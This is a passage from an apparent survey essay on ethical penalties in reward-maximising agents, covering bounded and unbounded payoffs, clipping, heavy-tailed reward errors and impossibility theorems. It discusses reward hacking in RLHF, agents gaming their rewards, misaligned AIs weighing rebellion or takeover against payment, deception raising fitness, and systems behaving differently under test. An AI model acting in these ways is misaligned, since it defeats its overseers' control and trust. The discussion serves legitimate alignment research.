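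Cross and colleagues suggest limiting optimisation instead, for instance with a quantiliser, which picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of its options. Suppose one option in 1,000 is a disaster that the payoff wrongly ranks first. A maximiser always chooses it, while a quantiliser that picks from the top 10% chooses it only 1% of the time, because it doesn't maximise expected value.

### Payoffs that people choose

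The argument that any act can be optimal applies equally to permitted acts. An agent that receives a payoff of 1 for accepting shutdown and 0 for anything else will accept shutdown. Gallow's theorem implies that infinitely many ways of assigning payoffs make that act uniquely best. Maximising expected value is therefore as compatible with safe goals as with dangerous ones. Ethical embedding is a way to construct suitable payoffs for small environments.

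Counting possible payoffs is also a poor guide to an agent whose payoff somebody chose or trained. Thorstad imagines assigning a value of 1 to an old lady being helped across the street and −100 to her being robbed. Swapping those values gives the preferences of a robber, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder greatly increases the number of wicked permutations without making wickedness much more likely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good payoff, though they think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Armstrong likewise regards the orthogonality thesis as mainly a warning to designers that making an agent intelligent won't give it good goals.

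This reply is reassuring only to the extent that training works well. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, came to value the keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Thorstad thinks we can learn little from such failures about more capable systems with much broader training. When Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it said no and gave moral reasons. This is some evidence of moral understanding, but Dung's distinction applies here too, and an answer in conversation is weak evidence of what a system would do if it could act.

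If we accept both replies, we can no longer claim that maximisers are dangerous simply because they maximise. The sceptics are still right that no theorem can derive good conduct from maximisation alone. Every positive result needs a premise about the agent, its payoff or its options, and someone must show that the premise holds for a particular machine. If the evidence about a trained machine's payoff comes only from sampled tests, the worst outcome remains possible under the second theorem of Cross and colleagues. It may be very improbable, perhaps because training strongly favours payoffs without narrow spikes, but only evidence about training could show this.

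## Unbounded payoffs and the effects of clipping

Nearly all the positive results assume that the payoff, or at least the task value, stays within a finite range. If task value has no limit, no finite ethical weight is large enough for the elementary theorem about ethical penalties to apply, because some forbidden act could always be worth more than the penalty.

The promise of a large enough reward can make the agent violate a constraint, even if the reward doesn't exist. Suppose the agent loses 9,000 for a violation, and a stranger offers it a reward for committing one. The agent thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the stranger will pay. Any offer above nine trillion then has an expected value above 9,000, so the agent accepts. Razdan points out in *Bounding the Long Tail* that an exploiter could reverse any of the agent's preferences this way without giving anything up, since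 the exploiter need not keep the promise. If no reward can be worth more than 100 to the agent, no promise from the stranger can outweigh the penalty.

Many of the models in earlier sections have a built-in bound on how much a policy can be worth. A finite Markov decision process has a largest single-step payoff r, so with a discount factor of γ no policy can be worth more than r/(1 − γ). If r is 12 and γ is 0.9, the bound is 120. The bound rises without limit as γ approaches 1.

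### Expected values that do not exist

Unbounded payoffs can also make expected values infinite, which leaves a maximiser unable to rank some options. In the St Petersburg game, which Nicolas Bernoulli devised in 1713, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The player wins 1 ducat if that happens on the first toss, 2 if it happens on the second, 4 on the third, and so on. Each of the infinitely many possible endings adds half a ducat to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite. If a forbidden act lets the maximiser play this game for free, the act's expected payoff is still infinite after any finite penalty.

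Daniel Bernoulli's solution was to value money on a logarithmic scale, so that each extra ducat matters less. *Relative Net Utility and the Saint Petersburg Paradox* (Muller and Marwala, 2019) recounts Menger's 1934 proof that this does not resolve the paradox if the prizes grow fast enough. If the prize on toss k is e raised to the power 2ᵏ, its logarithm is 2ᵏ, so every possible ending adds 1 to the expected utility, which is therefore infinite. The most popular explanation of the paradox is still a bound on utility or on the number of tosses.

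Although no casino could pay out such prizes, an agent that is open-minded about how the world works can face the same problem. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, de Blanc (2007) considers an agent that gives positive probability to every computable hypothesis consistent with its observations. Solomonoff's prior, a standard idealisation of learning from data, does this and favours hypotheses with short programs. De Blanc proves that if the agent's utility function is computable and unbounded, the expected utility of every untried action is undefined.

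The proof compares how fast utilities can grow with how fast probabilities can shrink:

1. List all programs in order, and let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs. No computable function stays above B. If some function F did, we could write a program that outputs F(p), where p is the program's own place in the list. B(p) would then be at least F(p), which is a contradiction.
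2. Turn each program that outputs a number into a hypothesis about the world. The hypothesis agrees with everything the agent has seen, then predicts an outcome whose utility is at least as large as that number.
3. A mechanical procedure can do this conversion, so some computable function limits how fast the probabilities of these hypotheses shrink. B outgrows that function infinitely often. For infinitely many hypotheses, the utility multiplied by the probability is therefore at least 1 in size.
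4. A sum with infinitely many terms of that size can't converge.

A short program can describe an enormous payoff, and the prior penalises only the program's length. More evidence doesn't help, because the hypotheses that predict these payoffs fit all the evidence so far.

The converse also holds, because if utility always lies between two fixed numbers, so does its expected value. A computable utility function therefore has well-defined expected values under such a prior if and only if it is bounded.

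*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to agents that act repeatedly. If utility depends on what the agent perceives and is unbounded above, every policy has an expected utility that is infinite or undefined. Adding an ethical term with a finite range doesn't change this, because the total is still unbounded. The rule "maximise expected payoff" therefore no longer picks out any policy, good or bad, so the theorem doesn't show that the agent would behave badly.

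An agent could also avoid this problem by ruling out some computable environments in advance, or by having a utility function that depends on something other than its own perceptions. Another option is an uncomputable utility function, such as the length of the shortest program that generates what the agent perceives, which is unbounded but has a finite expected value. De Blanc suggests that a bounded utility function may be the simplest solution.

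### Wilkinson's argument that the problem is real

Wilkinson (2026) argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that undefined expected values affect ordinary moral decisions. Suppose we add up everyone's welfare, giving it equal weight whenever they live, and rank acts by the expected total. Some acts may then have a value like that of the Pasadena game, another coin-tossing game, whose possible outcomes alternate between wins and losses. These outcomes contribute 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on to the expected value. Added in that order, the contributions come to about 0.69, but reordering them can give any total, so the game has no expected value.

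Wilkinson takes seriously the reply that no one will ever play such a game, and his main argument is instead about the distant future. By then, life may have spread to clusters so far apart that the expansion of the universe stops a disaster in one from reaching the others. He assumes that each cluster is at least as likely to found a new one as to die out. If the two rates are equal, the chance that the clusters' lifetimes add up to more than N years falls only in proportion to 1/√N. A future 100 times as large is then about a tenth as likely, which makes the expected size infinite. Since we don't know whether life in that future will be good or bad on average, the expected value has an infinite positive part and an infinite negative part, and their sum is undefined.

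Any nonzero probability that this model is correct makes the expected value of every option undefined. Endless growth may be physically impossible, but Wilkinson replies that we don't know it is. He defends a stronger rule for comparing such prospects, which extends expected value theory, rather than concluding that we should bound moral value.

A designer may need to bound more than the task value, because an ethical term that adds up everyone's welfare without limit can also have an undefined expected value.

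### Clipping before or after the penalty

The simplest way to bound a payoff is to clip it, which means replacing every value above a cap with the cap and every value below a floor with the floor. The result depends on whether the designer clips before or after subtracting the ethical penalty.

In the earlier example, the agent chooses between a harmless act with a task value of 10 and a forbidden act with a task value of 100, which causes one unit of harm with probability p. Without clipping, the agent prefers the harmless act only if the ethical weight λ is above 90/p.

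Clipping the task value at 20 before subtracting the penalty makes the forbidden act worth 20 − λp, so the break-even weight falls to 10/p. For a 1% risk, that is 1,000 instead of 9,000. If the cap were 10 or lower, the forbidden act would have no advantage, and any positive weight would be enough.

Suppose instead that the designer subtracts the penalty first and clips the whole payoff to between −50 and 50. If the forbidden act does no harm, its payoff of 100 becomes 50. If it does harm, its payoff is 100 − λ, which becomes −50 for any weight λ of 150 or more. Its expected payoff is then 50(1 − p) − 50p = 50 − 100p, and a larger weight can't lower it further.

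| Method | Expected payoff of the forbidden act | When the agent prefers the harmless act |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 100 − λp | λ above 90/p |
| Clip the task value at 20, then subtract the penalty | 20 − λp | λ above 10/p |
| Subtract the penalty, then clip to [−50, 50] | 50 − 100p, if λ is at least 150 | p above 0.4 |

When the whole payoff is clipped, the agent commits the forbidden act whenever the risk of harm is below 40%, no matter how large the weight is. Smaller weights deter it even less. At a weight of 50 or less, causing harm doesn't change the payoff, because 100 minus the penalty is still at or above the cap.

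A large weight can deter the act if the floor is low enough. If the cap stays at 50, the floor must be below 50 − 40/p, which is −3,950 for a 1% risk and about −40 million for a one-in-a-million risk.

Clipping the task value first also protects against future discoveries. If task values are clipped to between 0 and 20, a newly discovered forbidden act with a task value of a million still counts for only 20. Any weight above 20/δ then keeps the agent to permitted acts, however capable it becomes, as long as its actions, including any new ones, satisfy the gap assumption.

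Some developers of language models use the same order. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model trained to predict people's preferences scores a language model's answers, and training pushes those scores up. A penalty, usually based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new and old distributions of answers, discourages the language model from drifting too far from its original behaviour. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) recommends bounding the score before subtracting the penalty, so that the bound doesn't weaken the penalty.

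In Fu and colleagues' main experiment, training a model on unbounded scores raised the scores but made its answers worse. By the end, the model won only 0.1% of length-corrected comparisons with the version from before this training. When they passed the scores through an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, the model won 70.8%. A fixed ceiling on the score also helped, but clipping scores to within one standard deviation of their mean didn't. A ceiling that rises with the average may not restrain the scores much, although rescaling them by their running minimum and maximum did work.

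### What clipping hides

The agent is indifferent between harmless acts whose task value is above the cap. If the cap is 20, harmless acts worth 25 and 1,000 are tied, and the agent may pick either.

Clipping also changes how the agent treats risk, even when no ethical question arises. A 90% chance of 100 has an expected value of 90, but after clipping at 20 it is worth only 18, so the agent prefers a guaranteed 20.

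A floor is more dangerous, because below it the agent is indifferent between large harms and very large ones. If killing one person already brings the payoff to a floor of −50, killing a million more does not lower it further. An agent that expects to end at the floor has no reason to limit the damage, and would accept a 99% chance of a far worse disaster for a 1% chance of getting back above the floor.

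DeepMind's 2015 Atari agent could learn dozens of games with the same settings partly because its designers clipped every reward to between −1 and 1. In Ms. Pac-Man, a dot is worth 10 points and a ghost at least 200, but after clipping each is worth 1, so the agent has no reason to chase a ghost when a dot is nearer. In 2016, DeepMind researchers replaced clipping with a method that continually rescales the targets the agent learns from, so large rewards still count for more than small ones.

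In other settings, rare but large outcomes matter most. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to account for huge gains or losses if its designers clipped its profits.

A bounded payoff doesn't make an agent easily satisfied either. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, a reader worries about AIs that finish a task and then use up the world's resources to become ever more certain that they have finished it. Even with a capped payoff, an agent that gets 20 for finishing and is 99% sure it has finished can gain up to 0.2 in expected payoff by making sure.

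### Rare catastrophes in a population

Averages over a population of agents depend on bounds in the same way. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, people decide how much computing power each program's descendants get, and that allocation is the program's fitness. If fitness has a finite upper limit, f*, that programs can at least approach, and every program has at least a fixed chance, η, of producing a copy that only ever copies itself, then nearly the whole population ends up with fitness close to f*.

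Let μ(f) be the average utility to people of programs with fitness f. The paper's theorem is that if μ is continuous from 0 to f*, and therefore bounded, the population's expected utility converges to μ(f*). Programs with fitness near f* have average utility near μ(f*) because μ is continuous. The rest make up a shrinking share of the population, and if utilities lie between −M and M, theirs differ from μ(f*) by at most 2M. If their share after t generations is 1/t, they can move the average by at most 2M/t, which goes to zero.

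Without a bound, this last step fails. If the average utility of these stragglers falls to −t² while their share falls to 1/t, they contribute −t, so the population's expected utility falls without limit even though almost every program does well. The paper's counterexample sets a program's utility to log f, so a program with zero fitness has a utility of minus infinity. This represents a single program that causes a catastrophe, and any chance of such a program makes expected utility minus infinity.

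Clipping utility at −50 would restore the theorem without preventing any catastrophes. Each catastrophe would count as −50, and their effect on the average would disappear as they became rarer. That may be acceptable if each bad program does limited damage, but not if one is enough to destroy everything.

Fitness has to be bounded too. Otherwise, programs with zero fitness can repeatedly make up almost a fraction 1 − η of the population, even while average fitness grows without limit. μ(f*) may also be low. If people's judgement determines fitness and deceiving them raises it, evolution in this model maximises deception along with real capability.

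### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa and colleagues show that unbounded scores can also defeat the drift penalty used in training language models. They treat the score as the sum of an answer's true value and an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. If the scores of the original model's answers are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high expected score while its KL divergence from the original is arbitrarily close to zero. If the highest scores come from errors, such a policy's answers may be no better on average than the original model's.

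For example, a policy could nearly always behave like the original but, with probability 10/t, give an answer that scores above t. This would add roughly 10 or more to the expected score, whatever t is. The table shows the resulting divergence for a heavy tail, where the original model's chance of scoring above t is 1/t³, and for a light tail, where it is e⁻ᵗ. The last column uses the Rényi divergence of order 2 instead.

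| Score t | KL divergence, light tail | KL divergence, heavy tail | Rényi divergence, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 0.15 | 11.5 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 0.02 | 13.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 | 0.0003 | 18.4 |

With a light tail, the policy needs a KL divergence of about 10 to gain its extra 10 points, but with a heavy tail, the divergence it needs approaches zero as the jackpots become larger and rarer. No finite weight on the KL penalty can then outweigh the gain, just as no finite ethical weight can outweigh unlimited task value.

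Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true value are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true value grows without limit as the designer relaxes the penalty. They doubt that this independence holds in practice. The open reward models they tested seemed to have light tails. When they searched for answers with unusually high scores, they found that a policy that gave the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13.

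Bounding each score prevents the failure, but bounding only the average doesn't. If training applies an S-shaped curve to the expected score and then subtracts the drift penalty, a policy can get close to the top of the curve with rare, extremely high scores and almost no drift. Kwa and colleagues conclude that every near-optimal policy would then be only about as good as the original model.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) leaves the scores unbounded and instead strengthens the penalty by using Rényi divergence. This gives more weight to answers that have become many times more likely, so in the table it rises as the jackpots get rarer. For a broad class of heavy tails, Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on Rényi divergence also limits the expected score, though it doesn't guarantee that high-scoring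 answers are good. Because common reward models look light-tailed, they created heavy tails artificially, for example by raising scores to powers of up to 10. In these tests, higher-order Rényi penalties kept the training scores in closer agreement with those of a stronger reward model than the KL penalty did.

### Payoffs that level off

A payoff can also approach its upper limit smoothly. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to value each extra dollar less than the last, so that people can afford to pay a misaligned system not to rebel. The ideal is a system whose utility for w dollars is

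1 − e^(−αw),

where α measures its aversion to risk. Utility rises towards 1 but never reaches it. The system still maximises an expected value, with this utility as its payoff.

Suppose a system has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and gets nothing if it fails. If its utility were proportional to its resources, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to cooperate. Suppose instead that its utility from x dollars is 1 − e^(−αx), which can't exceed 1. If α is 0.01, rebellion has an expected utility of about 0.5. If the system thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it x dollars, cooperation has an expected utility of 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)), which exceeds 0.5 once x reaches about $394. If α is 10,000 times smaller, the payment has to be about $3.94 million.

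But if the system is more likely to succeed in a rebellion than to be paid, no payment is enough. The proposal therefore has conditional success but not any-power success, as Forethought acknowledges. In the newsletter discussion, a reader objects that such systems would rebel only when nobody could stop them, so people would get no warning. The reply is that people could pay misaligned systems to reveal themselves, which would provide a warning without the damage of a rebellion.

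This utility function is bounded above but not below. At α = 0.01, having $1,000 gives a utility within 0.00005 of the maximum, while owing $1,000 gives about −22,000. A system that valued human welfare this way might refuse an action that would almost certainly help people greatly if it added a tiny risk of a hellish future. Forethought adds that such a system might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out worse fates, and advises developers not to combine this kind of risk aversion with unconstrained welfare maximisation.

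Developers can also train systems only on small gambles. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* tests whether risk aversion learned from low-stakes choices carries over to choices with enormous stakes, using the language model Qwen3-8B. According to Forethought, it carries over substantially but imperfectly. A system could still behave differently when it has a real chance to take power than when a test question describes one.

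### Is a bound an idealisation or an ethical choice?

Razdan objects that bounding utility is ad hoc, because an agent could reasonably value every extra paperclip as much as the last. Razdan prefers that agents ignore any possibility less likely than a failure of their own reasoning. But this brings back the problems that Barrington found with ignoring small probabilities, such as verdicts that depend on how finely one divides an outcome.

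Continuity also gives a principled reason to bound utility. Suppose an agent with unbounded utility ranks infinite gambles, such as the St Petersburg game, as well as finite ones. It prefers the game to 2 ducats, and 2 ducats to nothing. Continuity requires some gamble between the game and nothing to be exactly as good as 2 ducats. But any positive chance of playing the game has infinite expected value, and a zero chance is worth nothing, so no such gamble exists. The agent therefore violates one of the axioms that justified modelling it as a maximiser.

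Bounded task value is usually a reasonable simplifying assumption. A freight program has a limited number of forms to fill in, and few employers would want it to pursue unlimited earnings whatever the consequences. The trading agent is an exception, though even there the cap could be well above any profit the firm expects.

A bound on harm is much harder to treat as a technicality, because it determines which risks the agent will take. With a cap of 50 and a floor of −1,000,000, the agent in the earlier example commits the forbidden act whenever the risk of harm is below about 1 in 25,000. Once the total harm is large enough, the floor also makes the agent give no weight to additional victims, which anyone who thinks that every life matters equally has to reject.

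Removing the floor also causes problems. If harm can grow without limit, de Blanc's theorem applies to losses, and an agent that gives every computable hypothesis a nonzero probability has an expected utility of minus infinity, or none at all, for every policy. Designers who want every further victim to count must therefore narrow the agent's hypotheses or use a different decision rule. They could keep a very low floor as a compromise, but the lower it is, the more the agent's everyday decisions depend on improbable disasters. With a floor of −1,000,000, a 1 in 10,000 chance of the worst outcome lowers expected utility by about 100, twice what the agent can gain from its task.

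## Whether a theorem proves anything when the ethics is written into the payoff

Suppose a designer gives an agent a payoff of 1 for a permitted act and 0 for a forbidden one, then proves that an agent maximising this payoff chooses a permitted act whenever it has one. The proof is valid, but its result is obvious from the definition of the payoff. Many theorems about ethical penalties look open to the same complaint, because a proof that a maximiser avoids forbidden acts seems to restate its premise if the payoff already penalises them.

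### Any rule can become a payoff

Armstrong notes that many rule-based moral systems are equivalent to maximising the expected value of a function that is 1 if the agent always decides correctly and 0 otherwise. He adds that any agent that makes finitely many decisions can be described as maximising some function. One way is to assign 1 to the exact sequence of decisions it makes and 0 to every other sequence, which works whether the agent is a forger or an honest program.

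Philosophers call this kind of translation consequentialising. In the 1990s, James Dreier argued that if a feature of an act matters in a moral theory, we can count it as part of the act's outcome, then rank outcomes so that the acts the theory permits come out best. Portmore takes the same approach when he proposes that my killing someone can rank lower, for me, than two killings by strangers. Campbell Brown replied in 2011 that some theories can't be translated if consequentialism has to meet certain conditions, such as ranking outcomes the same way for everyone. A theory also can't be translated if it implies that in some situations every available option is wrong, because at least one option in any finite list has the highest payoff.

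Even when the translation works, more than one payoff can express the same rule. With Armstrong's function, an agent's expected payoff is its probability of a spotless record. After one wrong decision, its payoff is 0 whatever it does next, so it has no reason to avoid a second. A payoff that subtracts 1 for each wrong decision removes this problem, but the agent would then commit one violation now to avoid committing two later. Both payoffs express the rule "never forge", and they lead to different conduct only when an agent can't keep it perfectly.

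### A premise that contains its conclusion

Some arguments are plainly circular. Spivack (2025), in *Logical Foundations for Ethical AI*, proposes "natural laws" for artificial minds, meaning principles that any rational agent would have to accept. One argument has three axioms: nobody can know all the consequences of an action, harmful actions have unbounded bad effects on others, and beneficial actions have limited but positive effects. Spivack concludes that, under uncertainty, beneficial actions are always better than harmful ones.

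The second and third axioms already determine the conclusion. If they instead assigned unlimited possible losses to helping people and limited gains to harming them, the same reasoning would make harm mandatory. The argument also works only if the agent cares about effects on others. A paperclip maximiser gives those effects no weight unless they change the number of paperclips, so the argument depends on the ethical term it was supposed to replace.

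Spivack also argues that a hostile agent will eventually be destroyed. If each hostile act has a 1% chance of provoking fatal retaliation, the agent's chance of surviving 1,000 such acts is about 0.004%. Spivack assumes that a cooperative agent's chance of survival stays stable. But if cooperation carries even a 0.1% risk of destruction per round, that agent's chance of survival also approaches zero, falling to about 0.005% after 10,000 rounds. Cooperation is still safer in this example, but only because we assigned it a lower risk.

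### What the penalty theorems add

A defender of the penalty theorems can reject Spivack's argument and still deny that the theorems are empty. Their conclusions follow from their premises, but this is true of every valid proof, so it can't be a fault in itself. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, points out that decision theorists have often drawn surprising conclusions, including expected utility maximisation, from a few simple conditions.

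An agent may still do what its payoff penalises, though the objection also assumes otherwise. The agent that maximises x − λx² is penalised for every forbidden amount of x, yet it chooses a forbidden amount at every weight λ. In the public civility game, an agent with an ethical weight of 0.2 throws garbage at someone despite the penalty, while an agent with a weight of 0.3 does not. A designer can use the theorems to work out what weight is enough to prevent the forbidden choice, and when no weight is.

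Such theorems can also show that the designer is asking for something impossible. Dargasz's delivery robot may have no policy that both minimises collisions and maximises rescues. In Szepesvári's example, no fixed weight selects the best policy under a harm budget. A guarantee for one rule doesn't automatically extend to several rules or many decisions. Nayebi needed conditions on the weights to prove that the safety components work together, and a limit on the discount factor to extend the proof to many rounds.

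These replies defend the theorems well, but only as results about enforcement. Suppose the designers of the civility game had mistakenly rewarded throwing garbage and penalised putting it in the bin. Ethical embedding would then have found a weight that made the agent throw garbage, by the same proof. The theorems therefore don't show where correct ethics could come from, and the circularity objection is correct on that point. They are useful only if someone can write the ethical term correctly or train a machine to learn it.

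### Impossible ethical terms

Some ethical terms that people might want can't exist. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, draws on population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several impossibility theorems in this field. The simplest concerns four conditions:

- Quality: there is some population, all with the same very high welfare, that is at least as good as any population of people whose lives are barely worth living, however many of them there are.
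- Dominance addition: making everyone better off and adding more people with lives worth living does not make things worse.
- Inequality aversion: take any group at a high level of welfare, and any middle and low levels. There is a larger group at the low level such that putting everyone in both groups at the middle level would be at least as good.
- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size, and one is perfectly equal and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, it is better.

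Each sounds reasonable, but together they contradict one another. Suppose lives are worth living above a welfare level of 0 and barely worth living at levels 1 to 3:

1. Start with the population that the quality condition describes, say a million people at level 90.
2. Raise them to level 91 and add an enormous crowd at level 1. By dominance addition, this is no worse than the original million.
3. Put everyone at level 2 instead. If the crowd is large enough, inequality aversion makes this at least as good as step 2.
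4. Raise everyone to level 3. By egalitarian dominance, this is better than step 3, and therefore better than the original million.
5. The quality condition says that the original million are at least as good as any population at level 3, which contradicts step 4.

A payoff function assigns each outcome a number, and numbers can't form a cycle like this, so every payoff function violates at least one condition. A weighted compromise between total and average welfare doesn't help. Suppose a designer chooses weights that make the two count equally for today's population. In a population 1,000 times as large, total welfare counts 1,000 times as much as average welfare, which hardly affects the payoff.

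Eckersley argues that learning the payoff from people can't avoid the problem either. People's answers to a series of pairwise comparisons will reflect the same conflict, and any learned function that ranks every outcome must violate one of the conditions. Eckersley would instead let the system treat some outcomes as incomparable, or give probabilities to competing rankings. If the system uses incomparability, it must leave at least two of the comparisons in the cycle open, because if only one were open, the others would settle it by transitivity.

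A system that can't compare its options still has to decide what to do. It could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random or look for a better option. Eckersley considers none of these ideal.

The theorem is a problem mainly for agents that have to rank whole populations, which may include systems that allocate doctors' time and money in a hospital. It matters much less for a simple prohibition, because the elementary theorem about ethical penalties requires only an ethical term that separates forbidden acts from permitted ones by a fixed gap. A penalty of 1 for every forged form does this without comparing populations. A designer could also give up one of the four conditions, as some philosophers do when they accept that enough lives barely worth living would be better than any given number of very happy ones. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a choice into a machine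 while people disagree so much about it.

### A small error with the worst result

Even when a correct payoff exists, a slightly wrong version of it can lead to the worst possible conduct. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove this for an example with three states. We can picture the states as days in the life of an orchestra whose manager is an AI agent:

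- On an idle day, the payoff is 0. If the agent looks for a booking, it has a small chance, ε, of finding one.
- On a rehearsal day, the payoff is −1. The agent can then schedule another rehearsal or go ahead with the concert.
- On a concert day, the payoff is a large number M, and the next day is idle.

Let ε be 1% and M be 100. The best policy is to look for bookings, rehearse once and perform. On average, this takes 100 idle days, one rehearsal and one concert, for a payoff of 99 over 102 days, or about 0.97 a day.

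Suppose the agent's payoff is correct except that it values a rehearsal at 5 instead of −1. Under this payoff, the policy that is actually best yields 105 over 102 days, or about 1.03 a day, while endless rehearsal yields 5 a day. The agent therefore finds a booking and rehearses forever. Its true payoff is −1 a day, the lowest any policy can achieve. Valuing a rehearsal at anything above about 0.99 has the same effect, so an error of 2 points is enough when a concert is worth 100.

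Marklund and colleagues are interested in errors that come from confusing means with ends. A rehearsal is unpleasant in itself but has a high long-run value, because a concert can follow the next day. They consider payoffs that are equivalent to

(1 − β)r + βV,

where r is the true payoff of a state, V is its long-run value under the best policy, and β measures how far the two are mixed up. They prove that for any fixed amount of mixing, however slight, an agent that maximises the mixed payoff gets a true average of −1, provided that M is large enough and ε is small enough. In the orchestra example, a β of just over 2% is enough.

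Learning from people's choices can produce this error. If Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, she may like the taste, or she may dislike it and care about her health. A common method of learning payoffs assumes that people consider only the immediate payoff. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people also consider the long-run value of where each option leads. If the learner is given only comparisons between single steps, but enough of them to connect all the states, then with unlimited data it learns V instead of r, so more choices of the same kind would not correct the error. In the orchestra example, the agent would rehearse forever whenever a concert is worth more than about 1.01.

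This is consistent with the earlier result that an agent loses at most 2e if its payoff is within e of the truth in every state. Here the error is about 2, so the bound is about 4, and the agent loses 1.97 a day. Concerts are rare, so the best policy earns only 0.97 a day, and an error of 2 is large by comparison. A designer could easily miss this by comparing the error with the largest payoff in the system, the 100 that a concert is worth.

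The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever the best states are hard to revisit and some unpleasant preparatory state is easy to stay in. They leave a general theorem to future work.

### A heavier weight on a mistaken estimate

Raising the ethical weight to prevent misconduct can turn good conduct into bad if the agent's estimate of harm is wrong. Suppose the freight program has a detector that estimates the probability that a form is forged, and the ethical term is minus that probability. The program can file an honest paper form worth 8 or a false electronic form worth 6. The detector gives the paper form a 1% chance of being forged because one figure is smudged. It gives the electronic form a zero chance because it has never seen a forgery in that format.

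| Ethical weight | Payoff of the honest form | Payoff of the forged form | What the program files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6 | Honest form |
| 100 | 7 | 6 | Honest form |
| 200 | 6 | 6 | Either |
| 9,000 | −82 | 6 | Forged form |

Without the ethical term, the program would have been honest. As the term's weight grows, task value matters less, and the program files whichever form the detector rates safest. If the detector gives every honest form a small suspicion score, the safest-rated form is a false one that it scores at zero.

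The elementary theorem applies only when errors are less than half the gap between forbidden and permitted acts. Here the true gap is 1 and the detector's error on the electronic form is also 1, so the guarantee doesn't apply at any weight.

Singh and colleagues found an error of this sort in one of their own experiments. For the dilemma about hunting distant monsters, they fitted a utility function to examples in which no episode had more than one violation. For episodes with a task score of 40, the function assigned −26.2 to one violation and −21.9 to three, so it ranked the worse episode higher. It correctly ranked clean episodes against those with one violation, but the examples provided no information about how to rank episodes with more. An agent could instead hand unfamiliar choices to a mentor, as Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent does.

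### Evidence from trained agents

Experiments could show whether ethical terms work in practice, but most are hard to compare. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) reviewed research published before January 4, 2024, starting from 605 search results. In 22 of the papers they list, researchers built the ethics into the reward function, and in eight they changed how the agent chooses its policy. Most of the papers did not explicitly state their ethical assumptions.

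Research teams rarely shared test settings, and they generally compared their agents with agents that had no ethics rather than with agents trained by rival methods. Such a comparison can show that a penalty changes behaviour, but it can't show that one way of representing ethics is better than another. Some of the tests also had little to do with ethics. In two papers, an agent had to play Pac-Man without eating the ghosts, and in another, a robot chef learned which meals its owner liked.

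In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) argue that rules fixed in advance often fail in ambiguous or changing conditions. They also argue that a single reward compresses several values into one number, which hides the trade-offs and encourages agents to exploit the reward. Different moral goals usually have no common scale, so the agent's behaviour depends on the units the designer happens to choose.

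Ghasemi and Crowley would rather train lasting dispositions such as honesty, then change the agent's incentives or partners and test whether it still behaves the same way. That would be a more demanding test than most of those in the review. But one method they recommend subtracts a weighted penalty when the agent departs from a model of virtuous behaviour, so the payoff again contains a weighted ethical term. They describe an earlier experiment, based on the game *Papers, Please*, in which an agent trained this way chose the virtuous action more often as the weight increased. Ghasemi and Crowley ask whether an agent can use such methods without reducing all ethical guidance to one number, and suggest that standard reinforcement learning may make that reduction unavoidable.

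Singh and colleagues made the sort of comparison the review found lacking. Their 2026 study compared four training methods across 183 training runs, each a billion steps of play, with three random starting points for each setting. They scored every agent with the same violation detector, using about 2,400 complete episodes for each setting. Without ethical training, agents killed harmless animals in 95% of episodes. Every method could bring these killings close to zero, but doing so lowered the task score by about 16%.

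The methods differed more when the rule allowed one violation per episode. The table shows how often agents with similar task scores exceeded that limit in the dilemma about harmless animals:

| Training method | Episodes with more than one violation |
|---|---|
| Rule applied to each episode | 0.4% |
| Adjustable weight tied to an average | 1.3% |
| Fixed ethical weight | 13.8% |

In the dilemma about cutting too much wood, agents trained under the per-episode rule committed more than one violation in 10% of episodes, compared with 55% for agents trained with the adjustable weight. That comparison is less reliable, because the agents had little incentive to use their budget and one training run collapsed. Singh and colleagues could learn almost nothing about compliance from the third dilemma, since even agents without ethical training hardly ever attacked distant monsters.

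On this evidence, training can make an agent follow a written rule closely in one game, though not perfectly. The experiments don't test whether the rule is good, because training and scoring used the same definitions of a violation. For example, the rule about monsters depends only on distance. An agent that kills a distant archer who is shooting at it therefore breaks the rule, though many people would call that self-defence.

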